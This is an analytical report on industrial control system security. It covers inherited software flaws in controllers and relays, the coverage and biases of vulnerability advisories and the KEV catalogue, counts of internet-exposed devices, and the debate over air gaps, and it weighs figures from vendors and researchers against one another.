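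Researchers reported flaws in the ProConOS protocols in 2014 and 2019, but the CVE records named only Phoenix Contact and its own controllers. In 2016 the 2014 flaw was reported again in Yokogawa's STARDOM controllers and received a new CVE number, with no mention of the old one. A count of CVEs would therefore include two flaws in two companies' products, when there was one flaw in a shared component. Customers of other manufacturers that used ProConOS would have found no CVE record naming their controllers.

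A controller that uses a licensed runtime may not have every flaw associated with it. Emerson's ControlWave controllers run ProConOS but communicate with engineers' computers through Emerson's own protocol, so they have the flaw in the runtime but not those in the ProConOS protocols. An owner who knows only which runtime a controller contains therefore can't be sure which advisories apply. These flaws are also not shared with office computers, which do not run controller programs.

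### Embedded Linux and old open-source code

When makers build Linux into a controller, they take on the flaws of a system that thousands of people examine. Siemens sells a version of its S7-1500 controller with an additional Linux system for customers' own applications. Siemens' *SSA-082556* (2025) lists multiple vulnerabilities in that system. Siemens published the notice in June 2025 and was still preparing fixes when it updated it in May 2026. Siemens also added the controller to the entry for one of the Linux kernel flaws in the vulnerability database GCVE. A plant that checked the entry would learn that its controller has the flaw, which is unusual for a flaw in Linux. The Linux system is separate from the control program, so a flaw there would not necessarily let an intruder change what the machinery does.

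There is better data on routers for industrial sites. Forescout's 2024 report *State of OT/IoT Routers in the Software Supply Chain*, produced with Finite State, a firm that analyses software components, covers the latest firmware for common models. According to Process Online's *Popular OT/IoT router firmware images exploitable*, the firmware images contained an average of 662 components and 161 known vulnerabilities. The typical open-source component was five and a half years old, and four years and four months behind the latest release. Even the newest images had old versions of the Linux kernel and OpenSSL, so a plant that installed every available update would still have had outdated components and known vulnerabilities.

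The 161 is probably an overestimate of the flaws that matter. Analysts get such figures by matching version numbers to lists of known flaws, but a manufacturer may have fixed a flaw without changing the version number, or the device may never run the flawed code. Version numbers are a poorer guide still for four of the images, which used heavily modified versions of their base operating system. Even so, remote access to a site often goes through a router, so the router's flaws can affect every controller behind it.

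Forescout later examined the converters that connect old serial equipment to modern networks. CSO Online's *Riddled with flaws, serial-to-Ethernet converters endanger critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the researchers analysed firmware from five major vendors and found many vulnerabilities and outdated open-source components. A 25-year-old controller with only a serial port has no network stack to inherit flaws from, but once an engineer connects it to a converter, anyone who takes over the converter can send it commands.

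Slow updating is common outside plants too. *AutoFirm* (2024) examined the firmware of internet-connected devices and found that 80% of reused libraries were at least 50 versions behind the newest. In 67.3% of cases, the outdated or vulnerable version stayed in the firmware. These are not OT products, but their resemblance to the industrial routers suggests that makers neglect old components for ordinary commercial reasons rather than because of anything special about plants.

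### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a formal list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions and suppliers. If makers supplied one with every controller, an owner who read about a flaw in the Treck stack could search the lists instead of writing to dozens of companies. Forescout blames the lack of SBOMs for much of the difficulty in tracing inherited flaws, as do Wetzels and colleagues.

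Without the maker's help, an analyst has to reconstruct the list from the finished firmware. *Automated SBOM-Driven Vulnerability Triage for IoT Firmware* (2026) explains why this is hard for embedded Linux. An office server keeps a record of its installed packages that an administrator can look up, but embedded Linux usually has no such record. To save space, makers remove the labels that would identify a library, or merge the library into a larger program, leaving no separate file. Analysts then have to recognise components by their characteristic traces, and they will miss some.

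Even a perfect SBOM for the firmware might not cover everything that runs on a controller. A contractor often writes the control program, and *PLC-Bin2Src* (2026), a paper on matching compiled controller programs to their source code, notes that developers reuse third-party libraries, some of which come only in compiled form. The plant may not know what those libraries contain. An SBOM also has no place to record that a protocol lacks a password. It can help an owner find inherited flaws, but it would not have revealed most of the weaknesses in OT:ICEFALL.

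### Relays, substation terminals and solar inverters

In the power grid, Hitachi Energy's Relion 670 and 650 protective relays run VxWorks and inherited two of the BadAlloc flaws. In June 2025, CISA warned in *Hitachi Energy Relion 670, 650 Series and SAM600-IO Product* that an attacker could corrupt the device's memory. Owners can install a fix for most newer versions. For older ones, from version 1.0 of the 650 series and 1.1 of the 670 series up to 2.2.0, Hitachi Energy offers only workarounds such as restricting network access. CISA knew of no attacks that used these flaws.

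Hitachi Energy's RTU500, a remote terminal unit for substations, has inherited flaws from open-source libraries that office and data-centre software also uses. CISA's *Hitachi Energy RTU500 Series*, from September 2025, covers seven vulnerabilities. Six are in OpenLDAP, which looks up user accounts, and in libexpat and libxml, which read structured text files. The seventh is in the unit's handling of IEC 61850, a communication standard for substations. Each can cause a loss of service, usually by making the unit restart, and most can be exploited only by a user who has already logged in. The OpenLDAP flaw has a CVE number from 2023. Owners of one older firmware line were told to update "when available".

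CISA's BadAlloc advisory lists the RTU500 as a VxWorks device, so a count of operating systems would group it with equipment that has little in common with office computers. Six of those seven flaws suggest that it has more in common with them. The 13% of firmware that runs Linux therefore underestimates how much firmware contains commodity code, though no study of controllers gives a better number. OpenSSL is another likely source of such code. WaterISAC's *CISA ICS Advisories, Additional Alerts, Updates, and Bulletins* (2026) reports that on 23 June CISA released an advisory on Siemens energy-sector products that use OpenSSL and a separate one on SIPROTEC 5, Siemens' family of protective relays.

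Solar inverters convert the current from solar panels into the form that the grid uses. A home inverter usually sends its readings through a small communication device, often called a dongle, to the maker's cloud service, and the owner checks them on a phone. Forescout's *SUN:DOWN* (2025) examined products from six of the largest makers, which together had 74% of worldwide shipments in 2022. It found 46 new vulnerabilities at three of them, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Most were in cloud services, and others were in a phone app and a dongle. The possible effects ranged from leaks of customers' data to control of their inverters. Forescout found nothing significant at Huawei, Ginlong Solis and GoodWe, but it had limited time and lacked test accounts for some makers, so this is weak evidence that their products are secure.

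Forescout also compiled 93 earlier CVEs in solar equipment from 34 vendors. Most disclosures concerned monitoring products or cloud services, and few concerned inverters. Inverter firmware can still be vulnerable. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (2026) matched the software versions of internet-connected solar equipment to known flaws and found 16 CVEs in SMA inverter firmware across almost 5,000 systems. The two findings are compatible because Forescout counted disclosures, and one disclosure can contain many CVEs. SMA was also the most common brand in the newer data, so its lead partly reflects its sales.

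*Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (2025) cites a Dutch government inspectorate that examined nine solar inverters and found that none met its cybersecurity requirements. Nine products are too few to estimate a failure rate for the market, but it is unlikely that all nine failed by chance.

Reliance on cloud services changes who can repair a flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-30512* (2025), which describes one of the Growatt flaws, lists the affected product as the company's "Cloud portal" and the fix as version 3.6.0. Growatt could update the portal once for all its customers, without site visits, whereas a relay owner has to schedule an outage for each device. But an intruder who got into the portal could also reach many customers' inverters at once, which a flaw in a single relay would not allow.

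## What security advisories record

Researchers who find flaws in controllers, relays or inverters usually report them to the maker, and the public learns of most of them from the advisories that follow. These advisories are the largest body of data on OT flaws. They reflect who writes them as much as what plants run, so they can give the impression that OT has little in common with Windows and Linux.

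### From a private report to a public notice

After someone reports a flaw, the maker confirms it, works out which products have it and obtains a CVE number. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) reports that 467 organisations in 40 countries can issue these numbers, most of them software makers. The maker then publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions and any fix or workaround.

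CISA often follows with an advisory of its own, numbered by date. ICSA-26-316-01 was the first for the 316th day of 2026, 12 November. Other countries' agencies pass these advisories on. JVN's *CISA ICS Advisory / ICS Medical Advisory* (2026), a Japanese notice, lists the five new CISA advisories from that day, all about Siemens products.

A CISA advisory opens with the flaw's severity score and how easily it can be exploited, followed by the vendor, the product and the type of vulnerability. One from November 2025, which the German coordination centre CERT@VDE relayed, covers workstation software for Rockwell Automation's safety systems. It gives a severity score of 8.6 out of 10 and warns that an attacker could exploit the flaw remotely and without much difficulty.

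Manufacturers revise advisories as they find more affected products or finish more fixes. Since January 2023, CISA has published only the first version of each advisory on Siemens products and refers readers to Siemens for updates. A plant that checks only CISA's version could miss a fix or not learn that one of its products has the flaw.

The open-source ICS Advisory Project turns CISA's notices into dashboards and tables that anyone can download. A weekly table in this style, *CISA ICS Advisories for 27 April* (2026), has columns for the maker, product, CVE number, severity score and industry. It has no column for where the flawed code came from, so an analyst who wants to separate a maker's own mistakes from inherited ones must read each advisory.

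### Counts of advisories since 2010

Forescout (2026) used the ICS Advisory Project's data to count CISA's ICS advisories. Between March 2010 and the end of January 2026, CISA issued 3,637 advisories on 12,174 vulnerabilities in 2,783 products from 689 makers. About 5% of the advisories were for medical devices. In 2011, the first full year, there were 67 advisories with 103 CVEs. In 2025 there were 508 with 2,155 CVEs, and the average number of CVEs per advisory had risen from 1.5 to 4.2.

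Severity scores have risen too. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily someone could exploit it and how much harm that could do to the affected system. Forescout found that the average score was 6.44 in 2010 and above 8 in 2024 and 2025. In 2025, 82% of advisories were rated high or critical.

Advisory counts do not show that equipment is getting worse. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026), a press release from a company that sells network sensors to plants, counts 282 advisories from Siemens and 104 from Rockwell Automation over 2024 and 2025. EmberOT attributes these high numbers to well-organised security teams, and notes that a maker with no CVEs may have no process for finding flaws. Forescout expects the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to make manufacturers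 disclose more, which would also raise the counts.

There is no full-year total for 2026 yet. CISA (2026) released 18 advisories on 14 May, many of them for Siemens products, and *ICS Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports 17 from Siemens in October's monthly round of fixes. These are batches, and 508 a year is already about two per working day, so they don't prove that the pace has increased. The evidence is better for water equipment. Industrial Cyber Brief (2026), an automated news summary, reports that federal advisories for that sector are at their highest since 2020.

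### Flaws without a CISA advisory

Many makers publish flaws that CISA does not cover. The ICS Advisory Project also tracks notices that 268 makers and national agencies published directly, and Forescout counted 6,737 vulnerabilities in them between January 2023 and January 2026. CISA had issued advisories for 40% of those from 2023, 58% from 2024 and 22% from 2025. Of the 2025 flaws that CISA left out, 61% had high or critical scores.

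The 22% is not the share of all OT flaws that CISA covers. If CISA's 2,155 CVEs for 2025 were 22% of the total, the total would be about 9,800, more than the makers and agencies published in three years. CISA's advisories must therefore include hundreds of flaws missing from the other set, probably because some makers rely on CISA to publish for them. Neither source is complete, so a plant needs both.

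EmberOT gives different figures for the same gap, with coverage falling from 28.3% in 2024 to 17.5% in 2025. The founder of the ICS Advisory Project co-wrote its report, so the data probably overlap with Forescout's. EmberOT's press release calls the percentage a share of vulnerabilities in one place and a share of advisories in another, which may explain some of the difference. Both companies found a sharp fall in 2025, which is a safer conclusion than either percentage.

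Securin, a security company, indexed 236 companies that supply equipment to US water systems and found almost twice as many vulnerabilities as public records list (Udinmwen, *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, 2026). It now tracks 1,935 flaws that affect the sector. This count depends on which suppliers Securin includes and how it matches flaws to products, but it is consistent with Forescout's finding that a plant cannot rely on CISA's list alone.

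### Which parts of a plant the advisories cover

Gonzalez, Alhenaki and Mirakhorli, in *Architectural Security Weaknesses in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, analysed the 988 advisories that CISA's industrial team published between March 2010 and September 2018. They wrote a program that searched each advisory for the names of 17 common components, such as operator screens and controllers. Operator screens appeared in 257 advisories, supervisory control software in 212, programmable logic controllers in 114 and engineering workstations in only 15.

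The method probably exaggerates the share for operator screens. The program counted the word "operator" as a sign that an advisory was about an operator screen, but an advisory on a pump controller might well mention the plant's operators. The program also found no component in 45% of the advisories, many of which may describe controllers only by model name. The researchers checked 50 matches by hand and found no errors, but a sample that small could miss a moderate error rate.

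Forescout sorted the advisories by network level and got a different order. It used the Purdue model, which numbers a plant's layers from the physical process (level 0) to the office (levels 4 and 5). Controllers (level 1) were the most affected type of equipment both in 2025 and historically. In 2025, systems that manage production across a site (level 3) came second and supervisory control systems (level 2) third. Forescout's ranking of controllers is more plausible because it doesn't depend on an advisory using a particular word.

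An advisory about an operator screen normally describes a mistake in the control-system maker's own code, so the flaw is specific to operational technology even when the screen runs on Windows. A high proportion of advisories about operator screens therefore doesn't mean that a high proportion of flaws are shared with commodity operating systems.

Dragos (2026) sorted advisories by where the affected equipment sits in the network. In its briefing slides, 73% of advisories concern equipment deep inside plant networks and 22% concern equipment on the border with the office network. The border equipment includes remote-access gateways and login systems, many of which offices also use, so directly shared flaws are probably common in the 22%, though some border products are made only for industry.

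### Types of mistake

Of the 988 advisories that Gonzalez and colleagues studied, 859 had a label from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of types of software weakness. In 540 of these, or 62.86%, at least one label referred to a design flaw, such as a missing login check. The researchers attribute this to makers who assumed their products would only run on protected networks.

The 62.86% depends on how the standard list classifies mistakes. The most common weakness it classes as design, in 142 advisories, was improper input validation, meaning a program accepts data without checking it properly. Many programmers would call that a coding error. If all 142 were coding errors and those advisories had no other design weakness, the design share would fall to 46%. Missing or weak logins would still be common, which agrees with what Wetzels and colleagues found when they took controllers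 apart.

The researchers then compared their 20 most common design weaknesses with a well-known list of the ten main risks in web applications. They matched 16 of the 20, largely because many operator screens are now web pages. Someone who knows how to test a company's website could therefore find some of the same errors in an operator screen. The effects can differ, because a device that stops working matters more when it is a controller than when it runs most websites. In a random sample of 70 advisories on improper input validation, Gonzalez and colleagues found that this was the usual result.

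More recent advisories show a similar pattern. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, counted weakness types in CISA's 2025 advisories and found improper input validation 73 times. Out-of-bounds memory reads and out-of-bounds memory writes each appeared 57 times, and stack-based buffer overflows appeared 42 times. Windows and Linux also have these three kinds of memory error.

### Advisories that pass on other people's flaws

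Some OT advisories exist only because of a flaw in software from outside the industry. On 21 October 2026 the PHP project disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Eight days later Siemens published a notice, listed by CERT@VDE, on which of its products were affected. In September Siemens had published a similar notice for a flaw in OpenSSL, with new versions ready for several products and more in preparation. Its notices on the Linux system in the S7-1500 controller also result from flaws in outside software. WaterISAC's list for June includes an advisory on how Linux kernel flaws affect products from B&R, a maker of industrial controls.

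None of the studies above measures what share of OT advisories cover inherited flaws. The tables that analysts use don't record it, and the answer would depend heavily on whether they counted advisories or CVEs. If CISA published 100 advisories, of which 95 described two flaws each in makers' own code and five passed on 60 Linux flaws each, inherited flaws would account for 5% of the advisories and 61% of the CVEs. These numbers are invented, but notices that cover a whole Linux system can list many flaws.

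The rise from 1.5 to 4.2 CVEs per advisory may partly reflect such bulk notices. It may also reflect makers collecting several months of their own fixes into one notice. Forescout's figures don't distinguish between the two.

The count would be too low in any case, because many makers don't know which components their products contain. A product with no published OpenSSL advisory may not contain OpenSSL, or it may contain an old copy that the maker has forgotten.

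### Opposite biases in two catalogues

CISA's industrial advisories leave out most directly shared flaws because Microsoft publishes Windows flaws separately. The invented water works had 30 distinct flaws in Windows and 80 in its embedded devices, so Windows accounted for 27%. An engineer who looked up the plant's equipment only in OT advisories would find at most the 80 embedded flaws. The directly shared portion would appear to be zero, although every operator screen still had all 30 Windows flaws.

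The KEV catalogue, which covers products of every kind, has the opposite bias. Huff and colleagues examined all 1,391 entries it contained on 1 August 2025. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to assign each product to a category from a standard list of products and services, based on the product's name and description. Operating systems, such as Windows and Linux, made up 25.2% of the entries, or about 350. Only two entries were classified as industrial control software.

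Huff and colleagues estimate that 65.4% of the entries, or about 910, could plausibly apply to something in a plant. The affected products include operating systems, web browsers, firewalls, network gateways and application servers. Offices also use almost all of these products. An intruder can exploit 73.6% of the plant-relevant entries without a user taking any action, such as opening a file.

The 65.4% is a rough estimate. It depends on a language model's labels and on the researchers' view of which product types plants use, and they didn't check any plant's inventory. A browser flaw is relevant to an engineering workstation only if the workstation has that browser. The estimate also counts a product type found in one plant in a hundred the same as one found in nearly all of them.

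Almost none of the OT flaws in CISA's industrial advisories are directly shared with commodity operating systems, but almost all of the flaws in the KEV catalogue that attackers have used against plant software are. Both results depend heavily on how the lists are made. Windows runs on more than a billion computers, and many security companies watch them for attacks. A controller that only a few thousand sites use and nobody monitors is much less likely to get a KEV entry, even if someone attacks it.

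### The small share that attackers have used

EmberOT counted 2,203 high- or critical-severity OT vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. The KEV catalogue listed 29 of them (1.3%). The press release gives the remainder as 98.4%, but it should be 98.7%. EmberOT concludes that plants spend most of their effort on flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

EmberOT's count of 29 OT flaws in KEV seems hard to reconcile with Huff and colleagues' count of two entries for industrial control software. The most likely explanation is that most of the 29 are inherited. If an OT maker issues an advisory about an exploited Linux flaw, EmberOT would count it as an OT flaw, while Huff and colleagues would count it under operating systems. Others could be flaws in industrial routers and firewalls, which fall into networking categories, and EmberOT also had several more months of entries. If most of the 29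 are inherited, the OT flaws that attackers are known to use are much more likely to be shared than OT flaws in general. EmberOT's press release doesn't list the 29, so this explanation remains an inference.

Dragos instead sorts flaws by urgency into "now", "next" and "never". "Now" flaws need immediate action. "Next" flaws are exploitable over the network but have no direct effect on operations, so a plant can deal with them through measures such as segmentation and monitoring, or wait for planned maintenance. "Never" flaws pose a possible threat but rarely justify any work. For 2025, Dragos put 71% of flaws in "next" and 27% in "never".

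Its publications disagree on the rest, and on how often severity scores are wrong. The briefing slides, the press release, the post that launched the review and a later post, Dragos' *OT Vulnerability Management*, give these figures:

| Dragos publication | "Now" | Flaws with wrong CVSS scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dragos, briefing slides | 2% | 15% |
| Dragos, *OT Vulnerability Management* | 3% | 15% |
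| Dragos, launch post | 3% | not given |
| Dragos, press release | 2% | 25% |

The difference between 2% and 3% is probably due to rounding. Added to the other shares of 71% and 27%, a "now" share of 2% gives a total of 100%, and 3% gives 101%, which can happen when a value near 2.5% is rounded up. Rounding can't explain the difference between 15% and 25%. Two of the three publications that give a figure report 15%, so that is the better one to use, unless the press release counted a different set of flaws.

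The slides show that Dragos's corrections raised the severity ratings of 64% of the flaws with wrong scores and lowered those of 31%. A plant that ranks its work by the published scores would therefore put off fixing some flaws that are worse than they look. About a quarter of advisories also came with no patch or mitigation, so the owner may have no fix to apply even when the score is correct.

Dragos doesn't say how many of its "now" flaws are in commodity products. In September 2025 it extended the sorting in its software to general programs and operating systems, but the 2% in its press release covers flaws relevant to industrial control systems, which may or may not include Windows flaws. The percentages also reflect Dragos's own judgement, and it sells the sorting as part of its product.

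### Exploitation records as a filter

The main argument for fixing exploited flaws first is that plants have limited time to install fixes. More than 40,000 CVEs become public each year, according to Huff and colleagues, and only about 200 are confirmed as exploited. Dragos reports that about 4% of the flaws it tracks are exploited and that intruders tend to reuse a small set that has worked before. A plant that can stop its equipment only a few times a year cannot install hundreds of fixes, so it makes sense to start with those that block attacks already under way elsewhere.

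Dragos argues that plants should treat exploited flaws as immediate priorities, but it doesn't follow this rule strictly itself. It put 2% or 3% of flaws in its "now" category and classed about 4% as exploited. If both percentages refer to the same set, Dragos left at least a quarter of the exploited flaws out of the "now" category, perhaps because intruders can rarely reach the affected equipment.

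The main objection is that somebody has to notice an attack before it can be recorded, and few plants are equipped to notice one. Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) reports that only 30% of OT networks have monitoring that shows what is happening on them. In the SANS Institute's survey, 12.6% of respondents said they could see every stage of an attack on their control systems. According to Dragos, 82% of organisations have no clear criteria for when an unexplained fault should lead to a security investigation. If a controller stops, technicians may restart or replace it and never look for an intruder.

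The catalogue also omits some flaws that people knew attackers were using. Of the exploited flaws that Forescout recorded in 2025, 71% were not in KEV, although that figure covers all kinds of products and Forescout promotes its own competing list. Securin found 20 exploited flaws in water suppliers' products that were not in KEV. In several incident cases, Dragos told makers about flaws that intruders were using, then waited more than 90 days for the makers to disclose them while attacks continued elsewhere. A KEV entry also requires a CVE number, so a command that needs no password may never qualify if the product's maker declined to assign it a CVE number.

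How much this matters depends on how many attacks go unseen. Suppose each exploited flaw was used at only one plant, and the plant had a 30% chance of noticing and reporting it, in line with Dragos's figure for visibility. EmberOT's 29 exploited flaws would then imply a true total of about 97, or 4.4% of the 2,203, and the filter would still be a good guide to where to start. If the chance were 5%, which may be closer to the truth for controllers, the total would be 580, or 26%, and the filter would miss most of what attackers use.

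A flaw is also more likely to be reported if it has more victims. If each plant had a 30% chance of reporting a flaw, one that intruders used at five plants would have an 83% chance of being reported by at least one of them. KEV is therefore better at recording flaws that criminals use widely, which are mostly in commodity products, than a controller flaw that a state's intruders use once against one grid operator. A plant that mainly fears ransomware can rely on KEV more than a transmission company that fears sabotage can.

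## Air gaps and exposure to the internet

An intruder can use a flaw only on a machine they can reach, either over a network or through something a person carries into the plant. A control room full of unpatched Windows computers may therefore be in less danger than a single up-to-date controller that anyone on the internet can contact. Owners of old equipment often rely on this and say their plant is isolated, but they may mean any of several arrangements.

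| Arrangement | What can cross between the plant and outside networks | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| True air gap | Nothing over a network | A person or supplier to carry something in |
| One-way link | Data leaving the plant | The same, because nothing can return along the link |
| Firewalled boundary | Whatever the firewall's rules allow, often in both directions | A valid login, a flaw in a boundary device or a mistake in the rules |
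| Flat network | Everything | Access to any office computer |

A firewall checks messages against rules, so it works only if its software and rules are sound. A one-way link, also called a data diode, depends on hardware instead. In the simplest type, engineers remove the parts of a fibre-optic connection that would carry light back towards the plant. A computer on the plant side sends copies of the historian's readings across, and another on the office side uses them to answer managers' queries. An intruder who takes over the office computer cannot use the link to reach the plant. The disadvantage is that most network protocols need replies, so nobody can use the link to repair a controller remotely or install an update.

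### How connections arise

Most connections exist because somebody needed one. The maker of a dosing controller puts a cellular modem in the cabinet so it can diagnose faults from its own office. The historian is usually linked to the plant's office network. An engineer on call at night uses a VPN (virtual private network), an encrypted connection that lets a distant computer work as if it were on site. Contractors bring laptops that they used at another plant the day before. Even a plant with none of these has to bring in new control programs and Windows fixes, often on a USB stick.

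Modems are probably the easiest of these to forget. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), from a company that scans the internet, reports that about 70% of exposed control-system hosts are on consumer and mobile networks. Many are at substations, pump houses and well sites where a cellular connection may be the only one available. After the 2026 attacks on exposed controllers, CISA warned that owners may have no record of modems installed by operators, vendors or contractors, and that routine scans may miss them.

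Connecting equipment through a mobile network also makes it hard to warn the owner, because the address leads to the phone company, which doesn't run the equipment. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) reports that when the researchers told a Dutch internet provider about 246 exposed systems, its security team replied that it would consider informing the customers. The researchers also wrote to four industrial plants in Germany. After 90 days none had answered, and the controllers were still online.

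### What site assessments found

Dragos found poor separation between office and plant networks in 81% of its assessments, according to the post that launched its latest annual review. Dragos judges what counts as poor, and a plant with a good firewall between the two networks could still fail if the firewall's rules allowed too many exceptions. Dragos doesn't give the number of assessments in the post, and its customers are not a random sample of plants.

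Older US government assessments, made by a team with no commercial interest in the results, point the same way. In the 2016 financial year ICS-CERT, whose work on industrial systems CISA later took over, carried out 130 assessments at sites in 12 of the 16 critical sectors. These comprised 32 sessions with its self-assessment tool, 55 design reviews and 43 checks of network architecture. Weak boundary protection was the most common problem for the third year running. *ICS CERT Releases 2016 Assessment Summary Report* (2017) lists 94 boundary findings, more than 13% of all weaknesses. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2016), the previous year's 638 weaknesses came only from design reviews and network checks. If ICS-CERT counted the same way in 2016, it made 94 boundary findings in 98 reviews. One site could have had several findings, so this doesn't give the share of sites affected,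 but the problem was clearly common.

Dragos also reports that 73% of all the incidents it has ever worked on involved compromised credentials for a VPN or a jump host, a server that remote users must log in to before they can reach anything else in the plant. The figure covers only organisations that had an incident, so it describes how intruders get in and can't be used to estimate how often they do. It also mostly concerns stolen logins, which work even on a patched VPN, although some intruders may have obtained them through a software flaw.

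### Counts of control devices on the internet

Assessors visit a few hundred plants at most. Internet scans cover the whole world, but only from outside the plants' networks. Several organisations contact every address on the older, IPv4 part of the internet and record which ones reply in an industrial protocol. Shadowserver's *Accessible ICS Report* describes a daily scan like this for 19 protocols. Shadowserver sends network owners a list of their devices that replied and advises them to block access at once unless the device is a decoy.

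The published totals differ widely. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) uses records from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. Mladenov and colleagues used raw data from Censys. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports scans by the security company Bitsight. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), joint research with Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, uses a much wider definition.

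| Source | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Devices, 15 protocols | 68,243 |
| Mladenov and colleagues | Addresses, 17 protocols, January 2025 | About 150,000, of which about 25% are suspected decoys |
| Umbelino | Addresses per month, 15 protocols, 2025 | About 180,000 |
| Censys | Hosts running control-system services and tools, early 2026 | About 134,000 |
| Palo Alto Networks | "OT-related" devices | Nearly 20 million |

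Palo Alto's figure is about 150 times Censys's. It must include many devices that don't communicate in an industrial protocol, so it isn't useful for estimating how many controllers outsiders can reach. The scanning method also affects the count. Mladenov and colleagues counted an address only if it completed an exchange in an industrial protocol. When they looked only for open ports, the numbered channels these protocols usually use, they found about 23 times as many hosts, nearly all of them irrelevant.

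Decoys are another source of error. Researchers and security companies run honeypots, which imitate controllers, to study intruders. Mladenov and colleagues looked for signs such as an address in a commercial data centre, where a real controller would be out of place, or an implausible number of services on one machine. They suspected that 15% of the hosts were decoys in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. Without the low-confidence cases, the 2024 share falls to about 10%. On the other hand, their tests would miss a good decoy.

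The total rose from about 140,000 in 2024 to about 150,000 in 2025, but without the suspected decoys it fell from about 120,000 to about 112,000. Mladenov and colleagues describe the number of real devices as increasing, which is hard to reconcile with their rounded figures. Decoys may account for all of the growth in the total.

Counting internet addresses can also overstate the number of devices, because many internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time. Of the apparently real devices that Mladenov and colleagues recorded in January 2024, only 68% were at the same address in late April, and about 45,000 new addresses had appeared. Most of the new addresses probably belonged to the same equipment. Counting every distinct address from the two dates as a device would give about 155,000, although neither date had more than 120,000.

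Umbelino uses monthly counts for this reason and warns against yearly ones, but even a monthly count will include some devices more than once. If addresses change at a steady rate, losing 32% in 111 days means losing about 10% in 30 days. A monthly count would then be at least a tenth too high, and more if some devices get a new address every day. That explains part of the gap between Bitsight's 180,000 and Censys's 134,000, and the choice of protocols probably explains some of the rest.

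Censys (2026) also revised its own numbers, saying in a note dated 27 August that it had removed hosts that were probably not real control devices. Before the correction, eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (2026) gave Asia's share as rising from 22.9% to 27%. The corrected rise is from 22% to 25%. The revision has a larger effect on comparisons of totals across years. SecurityWeek's *145,000 Systems Exposed to Web, Many Industrial Firms Hit by Attacks* put Censys's total in late 2024 at over 145,000 and Shodan's at roughly 110,000. Censys now gives about 129,000 for 2024. Its new total of 134,000 is 8% lower than the old 2024 figure but 4% higher than the revised one.

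The number of OT devices exposed to the internet is probably roughly flat. Bitsight's *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting* reported a 12% rise over the previous year, and the company expected the count to pass 200,000. Instead, Umbelino found that the count for the 13 protocols Bitsight had tracked throughout peaked in January 2025 and then stayed near 170,000. Longer-term trends differ by country. FutureCIO's *Forescout warns against security threats to exposed critical infrastructure* (2024) reports that exposure fell by 47% in the United States and 45% in Canada over seven years. Mladenov and colleagues' estimate of 110,000 to 120,000 genuine devices is the best available, because they made the most effort to exclude results that weren't genuine devices.

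Nobody knows what fraction of the world's controllers is exposed to the internet, because there is no worldwide inventory. Censys counted about 40,000 exposed devices in the United States in 2024. More than half were probably building controls, such as heating and lighting, and about 18,000 were more likely to be industrial. Losing control of an office's heating is usually much less serious than losing control of a water pump.

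### The flaws that scans reveal

Many controllers accept commands without a password, so an intruder who can reach an exposed one may not need a flaw in commodity software. Censys' *Internet-Connected Industrial Control Systems (Part One)* found that nearly half of the exposed operator screens it linked to water utilities also let anyone operate them without logging in.

Exposed controllers also have known flaws. In *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems*, Duque Anton, Fraunholz and colleagues (2021) found more than 13,000 devices from five controller families on the internet, and almost all had at least one known flaw. They inferred most of the flaws from the versions the devices reported, and expected some of the devices to be decoys. They took the details of each flaw mainly from the US National Vulnerability Database, so they could have missed inherited flaws whose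 records don't name the controllers.

Scans for industrial protocols make OT-specific weaknesses look more important than they are, because they miss ordinary Windows computers that engineers have opened to remote access. Such a computer replies like any office machine, and its reply may not show that it programs a turbine. Rodda and Mavroudis include remote-desktop servers, VPN gateways and engineering workstations among the ways into a plant, but their total of 68,243 comes from industrial protocols. They found more operator screens by analyzing screenshots with software.

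The division is becoming less clear as controllers gain features. Umbelino notes that newer ones often include a web server, a file server and the kind of remote login that administrators use on Linux machines, and Bitsight found that the number of industrial devices offering these services was slowly rising. One of the 15 protocols in Bitsight's total belongs to a program that runs on ordinary Linux or Windows computers and manages their backup power supplies, so some of the exposure counted as industrial is already commodity computing.

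### Is the air gap a myth?

Eric Byres, a controls engineer and security specialist, became known for calling the air gap a myth. He argued that a modern plant constantly needs outside information, including patches, new control programs and production recipes. If managers cut the network connection, engineers will bring the files in on laptops and USB sticks, which are harder to supervise. Critics took this as an attack on data diodes and firewalls. Byres replied in *SCADA Air Gaps* that he valued both and was disputing the belief that owners can truly isolate a control system from the outside world.

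The strongest evidence for Byres's view came from Sean McGurk, who had run the US government's national cybersecurity operations centre. McGurk said that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, his staff had never found a control network separate from the office network. They found 11 direct connections between the two on average, and as many as 250. The companies were not a random sample, but if air gaps were common, his staff should have found a few.

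Others objected that Byres had overstated his case. Digital Bond's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011) argues that the most sensitive systems still have old-fashioned air gaps, and that one-way links provide most of the benefit elsewhere. Its author had recently joined Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells such links, and so had a commercial interest in the argument, but the argument was correct about some industries.

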